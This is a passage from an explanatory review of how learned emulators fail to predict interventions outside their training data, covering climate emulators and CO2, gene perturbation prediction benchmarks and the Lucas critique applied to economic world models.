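An emulator could get this wrong and still fit the record. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the sea surface warmed by 1 K over the training period and the air over land warmed by 1.5 K (a change of 1 K is a change of 1°C). One emulator attributes all 1.5 K to the warmer sea. Another attributes 1.75 K of warming to the added carbon dioxide and 0.25 K of cooling to the warmer sea. Both reproduce the historical warming exactly. But if the sea now warms by 4 K while carbon dioxide stays the same, the first emulator predicts 6 K of warming over land and the second predicts 1 K of cooling.

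The real climate record is more informative than that school's record. During an El Niño, for example, the tropical Pacific warms for months without a matching jump in carbon dioxide, and ACE2 reproduces the resulting shifts in rainfall well. But an El Niño warms one region for a short time, so it is probably weak evidence of what happens when the whole ocean warms.

### Changing one input at a time

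Watt-Meyer and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level while the sea warmed as observed. The emulated stratosphere correctly stopped cooling, but the air near the ground wrongly lost much of its warming trend, mostly over land at high latitudes. They then trained a version without carbon dioxide as an input. Its stratosphere still cooled as the sea warmed, though too little, so the emulator had apparently used sea surface temperature as a substitute for carbon dioxide, with which it was correlated.

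They had no SHiELD run with fixed carbon dioxide for comparison. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) supplied one that started in 1979 and held carbon dioxide at that year's level. With the same warming sea surface, ACE2-SHiELD warmed the air near the ground by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, less than SHiELD did. The emulator's training data included the carbon dioxide level of 1979 and the sea temperatures of 2020, but never together. A check that each input stayed within its own training range would not have detected this new combination.

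A harsher test makes the sea surface 4 K warmer everywhere and leaves carbon dioxide at its historical values. Climate scientists have long used this experiment to study climate sensitivity. In physics-based models, land warms along with the sea. In ACE2-SHiELD, the air warmed too little over the ocean and cooled over land and sea ice. Clark and colleagues note that earlier research had found its rainfall response to such warming surprisingly realistic, so someone who looked only at rainfall could have missed the temperature errors.

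### Quadrupling carbon dioxide overnight

In both of these tests, the experimenter dictates the sea surface temperature. To let the sea respond, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, coupled the emulator to a slab ocean, which treats the upper ocean as a single well-mixed layer of water. The temperature T of the layer follows the equation

ρCh dT/dt = F + Q,

where ρ is the density of water, C its specific heat, h the depth of the layer, F the net energy it receives from the atmosphere, and Q the heat that currents bring in, which the researchers fix in advance. The deeper the layer, the more slowly it warms.

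They trained this version, ACE2-SOM, on 40 years of SHiELD output from each of three settled climates, with one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide concentration. It then did very well at three times the 1997 concentration, which was not in its training data. Its error in average surface temperature was 74 per cent smaller than that of a coarser version of SHiELD. In all these climates, however, the ocean had already adjusted to the carbon dioxide, so each concentration came with one kind of atmosphere and one range of sea temperatures.

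The researchers next quadrupled carbon dioxide in a single step, starting from the present-day climate. In SHiELD, the stratosphere cools over about 60 days and the lower atmosphere warms over years, as the ocean does. In ACE2-SOM, the stratosphere reached its final state in less than 15 days and the lower atmosphere in roughly 90. ACE2-SOM's simulated air grew warmer and moister without a corresponding input of energy. The researchers explain that the emulator was mainly predicting the typical climate for a given level of carbon dioxide, rather than how the atmosphere would change from its present state.

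The slab ocean warmed at a realistic rate partly by luck, because too much heat radiation reached the sea from above and errors in the other energy flows roughly cancelled the excess. The equation for T uses only the total F, so the ocean temperature did not reveal these errors.

In a further test, the researchers isolated the fault by changing only the carbon dioxide input, keeping the atmosphere and the surface identical, and looking at six flows of radiation. Physically, only the heat radiation that escapes to space and the heat radiation that reaches the ground from the air should respond noticeably. In ACE2-SOM, some of the flows of sunlight also changed, as did the heat radiation given off by the ground, which depends on the ground's temperature and not on the gas above. One of the flows that should have stayed constant did so in the chosen emulator, but not in others that differed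 only in the random numbers at the start of training. The training data did not determine how this flow should respond, so the result depended on those random numbers.

Training on more values of carbon dioxide did not help by itself. The researchers also trained emulators on a 70-year run in which the gas rose by 2 per cent a year, which gave the network a nearly continuous range of concentrations instead of three. The ocean still warmed in step with the gas throughout that run, and these emulators behaved much the same as before in the quadrupling and radiation tests.

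### Nine simulations with random carbon dioxide

Clark and colleagues repaired the emulator in 2026 by breaking the link in the training data. They ran nine new SHiELD simulations, each five years long after a short settling-in period. In all nine, the sea surface warmed on the same schedule, by 1 K a year on top of the normal seasons. Every 30 days the researchers drew a new carbon dioxide concentration,

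X = 2ⁿX₀,

with n drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. The central value X₀ was the 1997 concentration in three of the runs, twice that in three and four times that in the other three. A draw could therefore be as low as a quarter of the 1997 level or as high as sixteen times it. The scale is logarithmic because each doubling of the gas has a roughly equal effect on the energy balance, and 30 days gives the stratosphere time to adjust to each new level.

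This randomizes carbon dioxide, as the coin toss randomized attendance at the revision class. Sea temperature follows a fixed schedule, but only one of the two inputs needs to be random. Each run contains about 60 draws, so high and low concentrations occur over both cooler and warmer seas. The runs also extend the support of the data to sudden changes, which neither the historical record nor the settled climates contain.

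The new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, was trained on 90 simulated years: 30 from the historical runs, 30 from the settled climates and 30 from the random runs. ACE2-SHiELD was trained on about 132 years and ACE2-SOM on 120. The new emulator also has a different architecture and training objective, so comparing it with the older versions cannot isolate the effect of the data. The team therefore trained an otherwise identical emulator with the random runs replaced by 15 more historical years and 15 more years of settled climate. The table compares how closely each emulator followed SHiELD. The older emulator is ACE2-SHiELD in the first two tests and ACE2-SOM in the others.

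| Test | Older emulator | New emulator, no random runs | New emulator, with random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide fixed at 1979 level | Warms only about 0.3 K by 2020 | Reasonable near the ground, stratosphere too cold | Accurate at both levels |
| Sea surface 4 K warmer | Cools land, warms ocean air too little | Better, but still inaccurate | Typical error of 0.22 K |
| Carbon dioxide redrawn every 30 days | Surface air temperature jumps with the gas | Smaller errors, stratosphere adjusts too fast | Accurate |
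| Carbon dioxide quadrupled | Lower atmosphere settles in about 90 days | Slower, but still too fast, and wrong after ten years | Accurate over the full ten years |

The 0.22 K is the global root-mean-square difference from SHiELD's map of the temperature response. The new emulator performed about as well as its specialised predecessors on the older tests, such as recent decades and three times the 1997 concentration.

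The emulator trained without random runs did surprisingly well in the mildest test, probably in part because its training data combined two sources in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide are related differently. In the historical runs the ocean is still adjusting to the carbon dioxide, while in the settled climates it has finished adjusting. This difference provides some information about their separate effects, though too little for the harder tests. The new architecture may also have helped, and the experiments do not show how much each factor contributed.

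The repaired emulator also reproduced details that a simple correction to its temperatures would not have supplied. In the first week after a quadrupling of CO2, evaporation over the oceans falls in SHiELD and in the new emulator, whereas in ACE2-SOM it rose over most of the oceans. Less sunlight is also reflected to space over the oceans in SHiELD, mainly because there are fewer clouds. The new emulator has no variable for clouds, yet it shows this change in about the right places, including off the west coasts of Africa and the Americas.

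### What a conservation law could not supply

ACE2-SOM had warmed the air without the energy to do so, which suggests another repair, making the emulator conserve energy. Clark and colleagues tested this with and without the random runs. After each six-hour step, their program compares the net energy entering the atmosphere with the change in the atmosphere's energy content. It then corrects the temperature by the same amount everywhere to remove the difference. The constraint allows for a small unexplained heating of 1.13 watts per square metre in SHiELD itself.

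Without the random runs, the constraint slowed the emulator's response to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, but the emulator still responded faster than SHiELD. The constraint made no consistent difference when the sea was 4 K warmer or when carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level. The researchers give two reasons why it falls short. It guarantees that the energy budget balances but not that the flows of energy into and out of the atmosphere are correct, and a uniform correction cannot fix an error that varies from place to place. Energy conservation also gives only one equation per step for the whole planet, and an emulator can satisfy it while still attributing the sea's effect to carbon dioxide.

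An emulator trained on the random runs without the constraint still followed SHiELD's response to a quadrupling of CO2 and approximately conserved energy, so the constraint was hardly needed with these runs. The team kept it because it makes the results easier to interpret and did not reduce accuracy.

### How far the repair reaches

These accuracy figures all measure how closely the emulator matches SHiELD, not the real climate. SHiELD has biases, and in the slab-ocean runs its sea ice repeats the same yearly cycle however warm the planet becomes. The runs therefore omit an important feedback, in which melting ice exposes darker water that absorbs more sunlight, and an emulator that reproduced them perfectly would omit it too.

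Nobody can apply the remedy directly to observations, because that would require rerunning the real atmosphere with random carbon dioxide levels. A version of ACE trained on a reconstruction of the weather since 1940 also responds wrongly to a uniformly warmer sea. Clark and colleagues mention that some other emulators trained on the same reconstruction, without carbon dioxide as an input, respond more realistically to such warming than ACE. Architecture may therefore matter where experiments are impossible, but this does not show that those emulators could separate the two inputs if they had both.

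The repair covers only the inputs that the researchers varied. The emulator has no inputs for methane, nitrous oxide or aerosols, which also affect the climate. Aerosols would be especially hard to add, because a single global number cannot describe concentrations that differ from place to place.

The new emulator also has an instability that seems unrelated to its inputs. The team simulated 1,000 years in each of four steady climates, and the emulator remained stable in three. In year 506 of the fourth run, after a fluctuation in the stratospheric wind, the water in the stratosphere fell to almost nothing within a year. The air near the ground then warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years, although no input had changed. Further tests suggested that neither the random runs nor the energy constraint was the main cause, which remains unknown. An emulator that predicts the effects of short interventions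 well may therefore still become unstable over centuries.

### An ocean emulator in the climate of 6,000 years ago

An emulator trained on a single climate sometimes works in a new one. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on a physics-based simulation of the pre-industrial climate and then tested it on the conditions of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when a slightly different orbit of the Earth altered the seasons. The emulator predicts ocean temperature and salinity a month ahead from the present state of the ocean, the heat entering its surface, the force of the wind and the incoming sunlight.

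They chose this period because it is new to the emulator without being extreme. In every region they examined, at most 0.01 per cent of the ocean's temperature and salinity values fell outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7 per cent in a simulation of strong warming. The training simulation also had no long-term greenhouse gas trend that would push all the inputs in one direction.

The emulator reproduced much of the change in the seasons. Its seasonal changes in tropical Pacific sea surface temperature had a correlation of 0.84 with those in the physics-based model. For the upper 500 metres of the Pacific, the correlation was 0.87, although the emulator's changes were only about two-thirds as large as the physics-based model's. A network with the same architecture that received the surface conditions but not the state of the ocean reached a correlation of just 0.27 for the upper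 500 metres, which shows that the emulator had learned something about how the ocean itself behaves.

The emulator also separated the effects of its inputs usefully well. When Subel and Zanna changed only the heat entering the Southern Ocean, the water warmed near 60° south, and when they changed only the east–west wind, it cooled further north. Both responses match features of the physics-based simulation. The separate responses added up almost exactly to the response when all the inputs changed at once. This may be as much a weakness as a strength, because the real ocean could combine these influences in more complicated ways. Nobody has run the physics-based model with one influence changed at a time, so the question is open.

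The emulator did poorly below the surface layers. Between 200 and 1,000 metres, the correlation between its map of long-term temperature change and the correct one was 0.01. It missed the slow cooling that builds up over centuries. A version trained on the mid-Holocene and tested on the pre-industrial climate reached a correlation of only 0.30. Each variable stayed within its training range, but that was not enough for processes the emulator had never learned well.

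Subel and Zanna saved copies of their emulators at different stages of training. Copies with similar test errors on the training climate differed greatly in how well they responded to the new one. As training continued, the responses of the two emulators trained on the pre-industrial climate eventually got worse. In the Pacific, their average correlation with the correct response fell from at least 0.44 to 0.21 in one and 0.12 in the other. The researchers therefore reported results from an earlier copy instead of the one with the lowest error. They could recognise the decline only because they had a physics-based simulation of the mid-Holocene to compare with.

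## Predicting what a cell does when a gene is switched on or off

Biologists can turn genes up or down in real cells, but they cannot test every combination. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which makes roughly 200 million pairs. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks to predict the results of genetic experiments that nobody has run. Researchers can test a network by leaving some of the thousands of completed experiments out of its training data, then comparing its predictions with what the cells did.

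### Atlases of undisturbed cells

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of RNA is called the gene's expression. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell, producing a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. Public databases hold such counts for over 100 million cells, according to *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026). Most of these cells come from tissue or cultures in which nobody altered a gene. Biologists call large collections of data from such cells atlases.

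In a perturbation experiment, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down, then sequence the cell's RNA. Control cells go through the same procedure without a target gene. Chance largely determines which cell gets which perturbation, so the difference between perturbed and control cells estimates the effect of the intervention, much as the coin toss did for the revision class.

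Perturbation experiments are expensive and cell atlases are plentiful, so developers have pretrained large networks, called foundation models, on atlases and then fine-tuned them on small perturbation datasets. Two of the best known are scGPT, pretrained on 33 million cells, and Geneformer, pretrained on 30 million. Geneformer's developers wrote that it had "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics".

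Confounding is a reason for doubt, because two genes may rise and fall together only because a third gene controls both, and switching one off would then not change the other. Li, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, argue that a model cannot learn what interventions do from observational atlases alone. Fine-tuning does supply some interventional data, so the practical question is how much the atlas adds to it.

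### Two genes at once

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with deliberately simple formulas. They used an experiment on K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, in which biologists had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the networks on all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and did this five times with different random splits.

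Let y∅ be the average expression of every gene in the control cells, on a logarithmic scale, and let yA and yB be the averages after turning up gene A or gene B alone. The two baseline predictions for the pair are

no change: ŷ = y∅

additive: ŷ = yA + yB − y∅.

If a gene has a level of 3 in control cells, 4 with A turned up and 5 with B turned up, the additive formula predicts 6 with both turned up. Neither formula uses data on pairs.

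The researchers measured error as the L2 distance, √Σ(ŷ − y)², summed over the 1,000 genes with the highest expression in control cells. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive formula, even though they were trained on all the data the formula uses plus 62 pairs. The overall result was the same with other sets of genes and other measures of accuracy.

The additive formula cannot predict an interaction, which is a pair's effect that differs from the sum of the two single-gene effects. Interactions are the main reason to want a more complicated model. The researchers found 5,035 of them among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. They counted a network as predicting an interaction when its output differed from the additive prediction by more than a threshold, and compared true and false detections at every threshold. No network detected interactions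 better than the "no change" prediction did.

"No change" can detect interactions because its predictions often differ from those of the additive formula. If A and B each raise a gene's level by 1, the additive formula predicts a rise of 2 and "no change" predicts none. That difference counts as a prediction of buffering, an interaction in which the pair does less than the sum. Buffering occurred in 2.3 per cent of the measurements, whereas synergy, in which the pair does more than the sum, occurred in only 0.6 per cent. The networks also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and even more rarely predicted it correctly. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other foundation models did not vary across perturbations.

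### Genes missing from the perturbation data

Predicting the effect of perturbing a gene is harder when no training example perturbs that gene. A network called GEARS is designed to do this using Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do, while the foundation models rely on relationships between genes learned in pretraining. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested such predictions on three datasets in which biologists had turned genes down, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a cell line derived from the retina.

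The additive formula is no use here because yA is unknown. The simplest substitute is the mean over the N perturbations in the training data,

ŷ = b = (1/N) Σ yᵢ,

which is the same prediction for every new gene. The researchers also fitted a linear model,

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b.

Y has a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G contains ten numbers for each measured gene, P contains ten for each perturbed gene, and W is the fitted matrix that links them. None of the deep networks consistently beat either the mean or the linear model.

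Because G and P can come from any source, the linear model can also be used to measure how much pretraining helps. When the researchers took G from scGPT or scFoundation, another atlas model, the linear model beat the mean but did not consistently beat the version that got all its numbers from the training data. When they took P from a separate perturbation experiment, the linear model consistently beat every other method. They concluded that pretraining on atlases gave only a small benefit over random numbers, while pretraining on perturbation data improved the predictions.

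This fits the argument about confounding but doesn't test it cleanly. The separate experiment could provide numbers for a gene only if it had perturbed that gene. The researchers used K562 data to help predict results in RPE1 cells and vice versa, and for the third dataset the separate experiment also used K562 cells. The best-performing model therefore had indirect information about the intervention it was predicting. Its success shows that an intervention's results carry over well from one experiment to another, but it is much weaker evidence that perturbation data help predict the effects of perturbing genes that nobody has perturbed before.

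Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that one of the three datasets labelled some perturbed cells as controls in the version distributed with GEARS. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used that version. Their main finding probably still holds, because the other two datasets showed the same trend, and Wong and colleagues, using corrected labels, also found that a mean prediction beat GEARS and scGPT at predicting changes across all genes.

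### How a wrong prediction can correlate at 0.95

Developers had reported much better results for some of these networks, partly because they scored predictions of absolute expression. In an invented example, a cell has five genes, and the perturbation changes the expression of two.

| | Control | Observed after perturbation | Prediction: no change | Prediction: wrong direction | Prediction: double the effect |
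|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gene 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gene 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gene 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Gene 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Correlation with observed levels | | | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with observed changes | | | undefined | −1 | 1 |
| L2 error | | | 1.41 | 2.12 | 1.41 |

The wrong-direction prediction gets the direction of change wrong for both affected genes, yet its correlation with the observed levels is 0.95. Gene 1 is far more active than gene 5 with or without the perturbation, and any prediction that preserves such differences will correlate well. Subtracting the control levels from both the predicted and observed levels before computing the correlation removes the effect of these baseline differences.

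The problem is worse in real cells because thousands of their genes barely respond. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. For genes absent from the training perturbations, the correlation between predicted and measured absolute expression exceeded 0.95 on most datasets. It tended to be highest where the perturbations had the least effect, because those cells looked like controls. Scores based on changes in expression instead improved as effects grew. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) reports an extreme case in which GEARS had a correlation of 0.977 with absolute expression but only 0.076 with the changes. Predicting the average training change for every gene gave a correlation of 0.267 with the changes.

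### What each score measures

The usual change-based score, Pearson delta, is the correlation between ŷ − y∅ and y − y∅. It doesn't depend on the size of the predicted effect, so the last prediction in the table gets a perfect 1.

A larger difficulty is that many perturbations have effects in common, such as stressing the cell or stopping it from dividing. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one RPE1 experiment, 46 per cent of perturbed cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25 per cent of controls. A model can score well by predicting these general effects without knowing which gene was perturbed. On Pearson delta, the mean baseline beat all three networks in the study on all ten datasets. *Systema* proposes measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the average control cell, so that only effects specific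 to a perturbation count. Measured this way, some methods still partly recovered the effects of perturbing groups of genes with related functions.

Squared error has a different bias, in that it can favor a prediction of no response over estimates that are noisy but right on average. Suppose a gene's true response is 1, and a network's estimates average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Their expected squared error is 4, while a prediction of no response has a squared error of only 1. A network that loses to a simple baseline on squared error may therefore still have learned something about the gene, but its estimates are too noisy to use as they stand.

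*Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, 2025) lists the strengths and weaknesses of the common scores. The following table draws on that list and on the work above.

| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| L2 or squared error | Distance from the observed expression | Noise in unaffected genes can hide the effect |
| Correlation of absolute expression | Similarity of the whole profile | Close to 1 for almost any prediction |
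| Correlation of changes from control | Pattern and direction of the effect | Ignores size and gives credit for shared effects |
| Correlation of changes from the average perturbed cell | What is specific to this perturbation | No obvious baseline to compare with |
| Rank | Whether the prediction for this gene matches its result better than the predictions for other genes do | Depends on how similar the perturbations are |
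| Error weighted towards the most affected genes | Accuracy where the cell responds | Little penalty for predicting changes that don't happen |

The mean baseline predicts the same thing for every gene, so it does no better than chance on rank scores. Wu et al. (2025) found in *PerturBench* that widely used networks can also collapse towards a single prediction, so they recommend using rank scores alongside error. Li and colleagues saw this happen to scGPT, whose predictions moved closer to the population average as fine-tuning went on.

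### The case for foundation models

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) attribute deep networks' apparent failure to beat simple baselines to the scores used. They first tested whether each score could distinguish a good prediction from a useless one. The good prediction was a positive control, which essentially consists of resampled cells that received the same perturbation, as Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. A score that barely separates this control from the mean baseline cannot show that a network is good. Across 14 datasets, squared error and Pearson delta often failed the test, while weighted and rank-based scores passed. On the scores that passed, deep networks beat the mean, "no change" and linear baselines.

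That is good evidence that the networks' predictions contain some information about individual genes. But the networks beat the additive formula only in some cases, and a biologist who already had the single-gene results would use that formula. Weighted scores also favour a model that predicts too many changes, since most of the weight is on genes that did change.

Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, make a stronger case, because their main score is ordinary L2 error on the predicted changes. They tested more than 600 models. Most of these represent each gene by an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it, and predict a gene's response by averaging the measured responses of the training genes with the most similar embeddings. Cole and colleagues also saw no clear benefit from foundation models on the 105 single perturbations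 from the experiment that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used for pairs. But on a larger collection, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some embeddings gave much better predictions than the baselines. In K562 cells, the best one closed 77 per cent of the gap between the mean baseline and the estimated experimental error, beyond which measurement noise would hide any further improvement. A network that combined all the embeddings reached this limit in two of the four cell lines.

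The ten best embeddings all came from prior knowledge, such as maps of which proteins interact, annotations of gene function and written descriptions of genes. Embeddings from scGPT and from AIDO.Cell, an atlas model from the researchers' own company, GenBio AI, ranked below those ten but beat a simple statistical summary of the control cells. Geneformer's embeddings ranked below the mean baseline. "Foundation model" is a broad term here, and the results are compatible with the earlier finding that atlases add little. Biologists established many gene functions by disabling a gene and recording what happened, so prior knowledge probably includes evidence from interventions that an atlas lacks.

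Results for drugs were mixed. When Cole and colleagues predicted the size of expression changes caused by drugs absent from the training data, no embedding convincingly beat the baselines. When they predicted only which genes would go significantly up or down, some embeddings clearly beat the baselines on the larger of two drug datasets, and those based on the drug's target did best. Cole and colleagues suggest that drug effects are harder to predict because a drug is more likely to act on several proteins or pathways at once.

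### Where the newest models stand

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. None of the test genes had been perturbed in the training data. The best method overall was a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, with Gene Ontology annotations as its inputs. *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* (Csendes and colleagues, 2025) had found that such a model beat scGPT and scFoundation by a large margin. In the new comparison, a random forest that used scFoundation's embeddings came second. Atlas pretraining evidently captures something useful about genes, and a simple predictor may be a better way to extract it than fine-tuning the whole network.

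Both random forests outperformed the Large Perturbation Model, a network trained on many perturbation experiments instead of an atlas. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) had reported that this model did significantly better than the leading methods in every setting tested. Training on interventions therefore does not guarantee better predictions than a simpler method with good inputs.

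Panagopoulos and colleagues also found a fault in a common way of scoring predictions. Many methods output one average profile per perturbation, and the scoring software copies it to match the number of real cells before testing which genes changed significantly. The copies have no variation, so even tiny differences from the controls look statistically significant. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times too large. In their comparison, 67 per cent of all perturbation-gene pairs were called significant. One popular score, the precision of the list of changed genes, then depends heavily on the length of the list. Going from the top 50 genes to the longest list changed which method scored best in 87 per cent of comparisons.

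Other work also favours simple predictors with informative inputs. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) introduces a deep network that achieved a Pearson delta of 0.460, the best of the deep networks in the comparison, but a linear model with embeddings of written gene descriptions reached 0.515.

*PerturbDiff* (2026) reports a more favourable result for deep learning. Its network, which predicts how a whole population of cells shifts, beat its competitors on nearly all of 12 scores on two large datasets, one of immune cells and one of drug treatments. It came second on a smaller genetic dataset. Pretraining on additional cell data without matched perturbation results improved the network, which suggests that observational data can help.

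No network has yet performed best consistently across datasets and scores. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions to a public competition in 2025, and Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that such models do not yet consistently outperform naive baselines. Predicting responses in a new type of cell is also difficult, even when the perturbation is familiar, and none of the methods that Li and colleagues tested did so reliably. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, predicted these responses by taking a weighted average of the responses of other cell types, with more weight on the most similar ones, and rescaling the result. On four datasets, this method matched or beat scGen, a standard deep network for the task, on almost every score.

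## Learned simulators asked about new actions and new policies

People often change their plans when they learn of a new policy, whereas a cell does not prepare for a gene edit. A simulator trained on people's behaviour under the old policy may therefore mispredict how they behave under the new one, even if its training data is unconfounded. Economists debated this problem long before anyone trained neural networks to simulate economies.

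### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, economists were fitting large statistical models to national records and using them to advise governments. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that such models could not reliably predict the effects of new policies, an argument now called the Lucas critique. The models' equations summarise the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so it also changes the decisions and the equations needed to summarise them.

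Suppose, as a simplified example, that a country's unemployment rate in per cent is

U = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed wages. If prices rise faster than expected, labour is cheap relative to what firms can charge, so they hire more people. For decades the central bank has aimed for 2 per cent inflation and missed by small random amounts, and everyone expects 2 per cent. Every year in the records therefore satisfies U = 7 − 0.5π, and a predictor fitted to them learns this line exactly.

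The government now asks what would happen if the central bank kept inflation at 6 per cent. The predictor outputs an unemployment rate of 4 per cent. That may be right for the first year, while wages still reflect the old expectation. Once people expect 6 per cent, the gap between actual and expected inflation is zero, and unemployment returns to 6 per cent, its average under the old policy, while inflation remains higher than before.

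Confounding did not cause this error. The central bank's misses were random, so the records resemble a trial, and −0.5 correctly measures the effect of one year's unexpected inflation. But the government asked about the effect of the rule that sets inflation every year, which −0.5 does not measure. Adding expected inflation as an input would not have helped, because it was always 2 per cent in the data.

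Many economists responded by building models from people's preferences, the available technology and the economy's resources, which they hoped a new policy would not change. The standard model of this kind is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. To study a new policy rule, an economist puts the rule into the model and solves again for how households and firms would behave if they understood it.

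Whether this escapes the critique is disputed. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on an economics blog, calls the belief that these models are immune "mind-boggling". The models also assume that people correctly anticipate future prices. If people form their expectations differently, the estimated parameters may reflect the difference and shift when policy changes.

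### From economic models to world models

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. A robot's planner can use one to compare actions before trying any of them. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that a world model trained only on observed transitions has the same gap between prediction and intervention as other predictors. For instance, a model trained on video of careful drivers could predict that a car will slow down at a red light even when a user asks what happens if the driver accelerates.

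In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) tested how badly learned simulators fail when economic policy changes. The test, DSGE-Gym, uses eight simulated economies, each following a DSGE model. Because the economies are simulated, Xu could change the policy rule and solve the model again to find the true outcome in that economy.

Xu trained five kinds of predictor on 5,000 simulated quarters from each economy. One was linear, one was a small neural network, and three were sequence models, which also use the preceding quarters. All five predict the economy's next state from its current state and the next quarter's shocks, such as a jump in productivity, without receiving the policy rule as an input.

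The simplest economy has 11 variables. Xu measured errors relative to each variable's standard deviation in the training data. Under familiar conditions, the errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08. When shocks were five standard deviations instead of one, the sequence models' errors rose to between 3.3 and 3.8, compared with 0.25 for the linear predictor and 0.38 for the small network. Under a new rule that raised government spending and made its changes last longer, the five predictors' errors ranged from 0.69 to 2.91.

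More flexible predictors did worse far from their training data, even when the economy they were predicting was linear. That economy, the largest in the test, was Xu's linear approximation of a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank. A linear predictor therefore had the right form, and its error under large shocks was 0.33. The sequence models could in principle have learned the same relation, but their errors were about 3.4 to 3.5. Xu tuned all the predictors only modestly, so better-trained ones might fail less badly.

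### Training on policies that history never tried

Xu then trained the same predictors on a wider range of simulated data, keeping the total at 5,000 quarters. Of these, 3,000 had shocks of one to five standard deviations, and 2,000 came from four alternative policy rules. The table gives the range of errors across the five predictors when the policy rule changes.

| New policy rule | Economy moves to new states? | Error after ordinary training | Error after wider training |
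|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | Yes | 0.69 to 2.91 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | Yes | 3.35 to 5.68 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Higher carbon tax | Yes | 4.56 to 6.91 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | Yes | 12.90 to 18.88 | 0.03 to 0.72 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | No | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Taxes react more strongly to debt and spending | No | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
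| Central banks respond to the exchange rate | No | 0.16 to 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.24 |

Wider training cut the error by a factor of roughly 10 to 280 in the first three economies and by as much as about 670 in the fourth. These policies move the economy outside the range of the ordinary training data. Lowering the cost of entry, for instance, raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units, while in the ordinary data it stays close to 8.7. Predictors trained only on the ordinary data had to extrapolate, and the wider data gave them examples from the new region.

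The other three policies keep the economy closer to its usual state, mostly within conditions that the ordinary data already cover. The errors were therefore already small, and wider training had little to correct. It made no difference to some of the sequence models or made them slightly worse. In the central bank's 230-variable economy, where the new rule also produced only small errors, wider training raised the sequence models' errors from 0.16–0.19 to 0.25–0.42. Xu attributes this to networks too small to learn so many variables over a wider range.

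The errors that remain when no new states arise may show Lucas's effect more directly. When the central bank reacts more strongly to inflation, all five predictors are wrong by almost the same amount, although they extrapolate very differently under large shocks. This suggests a common cause, probably that the rule and people's responses to it have changed. Xu explains that some relations still hold when the rule changes. For example, next quarter's stock of machines is still this quarter's stock minus wear plus new investment. But investment and prices depend on what people expect policy to be for years ahead, so predicting them correctly requires solving the model again.

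Wider training was less reliable against large shocks. It cut the sequence models' errors by roughly 40 to 60 per cent in the simplest economy but raised them in the carbon-tax and firm-entry economies. It also made these models less accurate under ordinary conditions.

The four alternative rules in the wider data include the one Xu used for the test, so the large improvements came from predictors that had seen examples of the test policy and did not have to extrapolate to a new one. Only someone with a simulator could produce those examples. The climate researchers' runs with random carbon dioxide likewise relied on a physics-based model. Xu has not yet reported a test on a withheld rule, or a comparison with equally wide data from a cruder simulator, so it is unclear how much the economic theory itself contributed.

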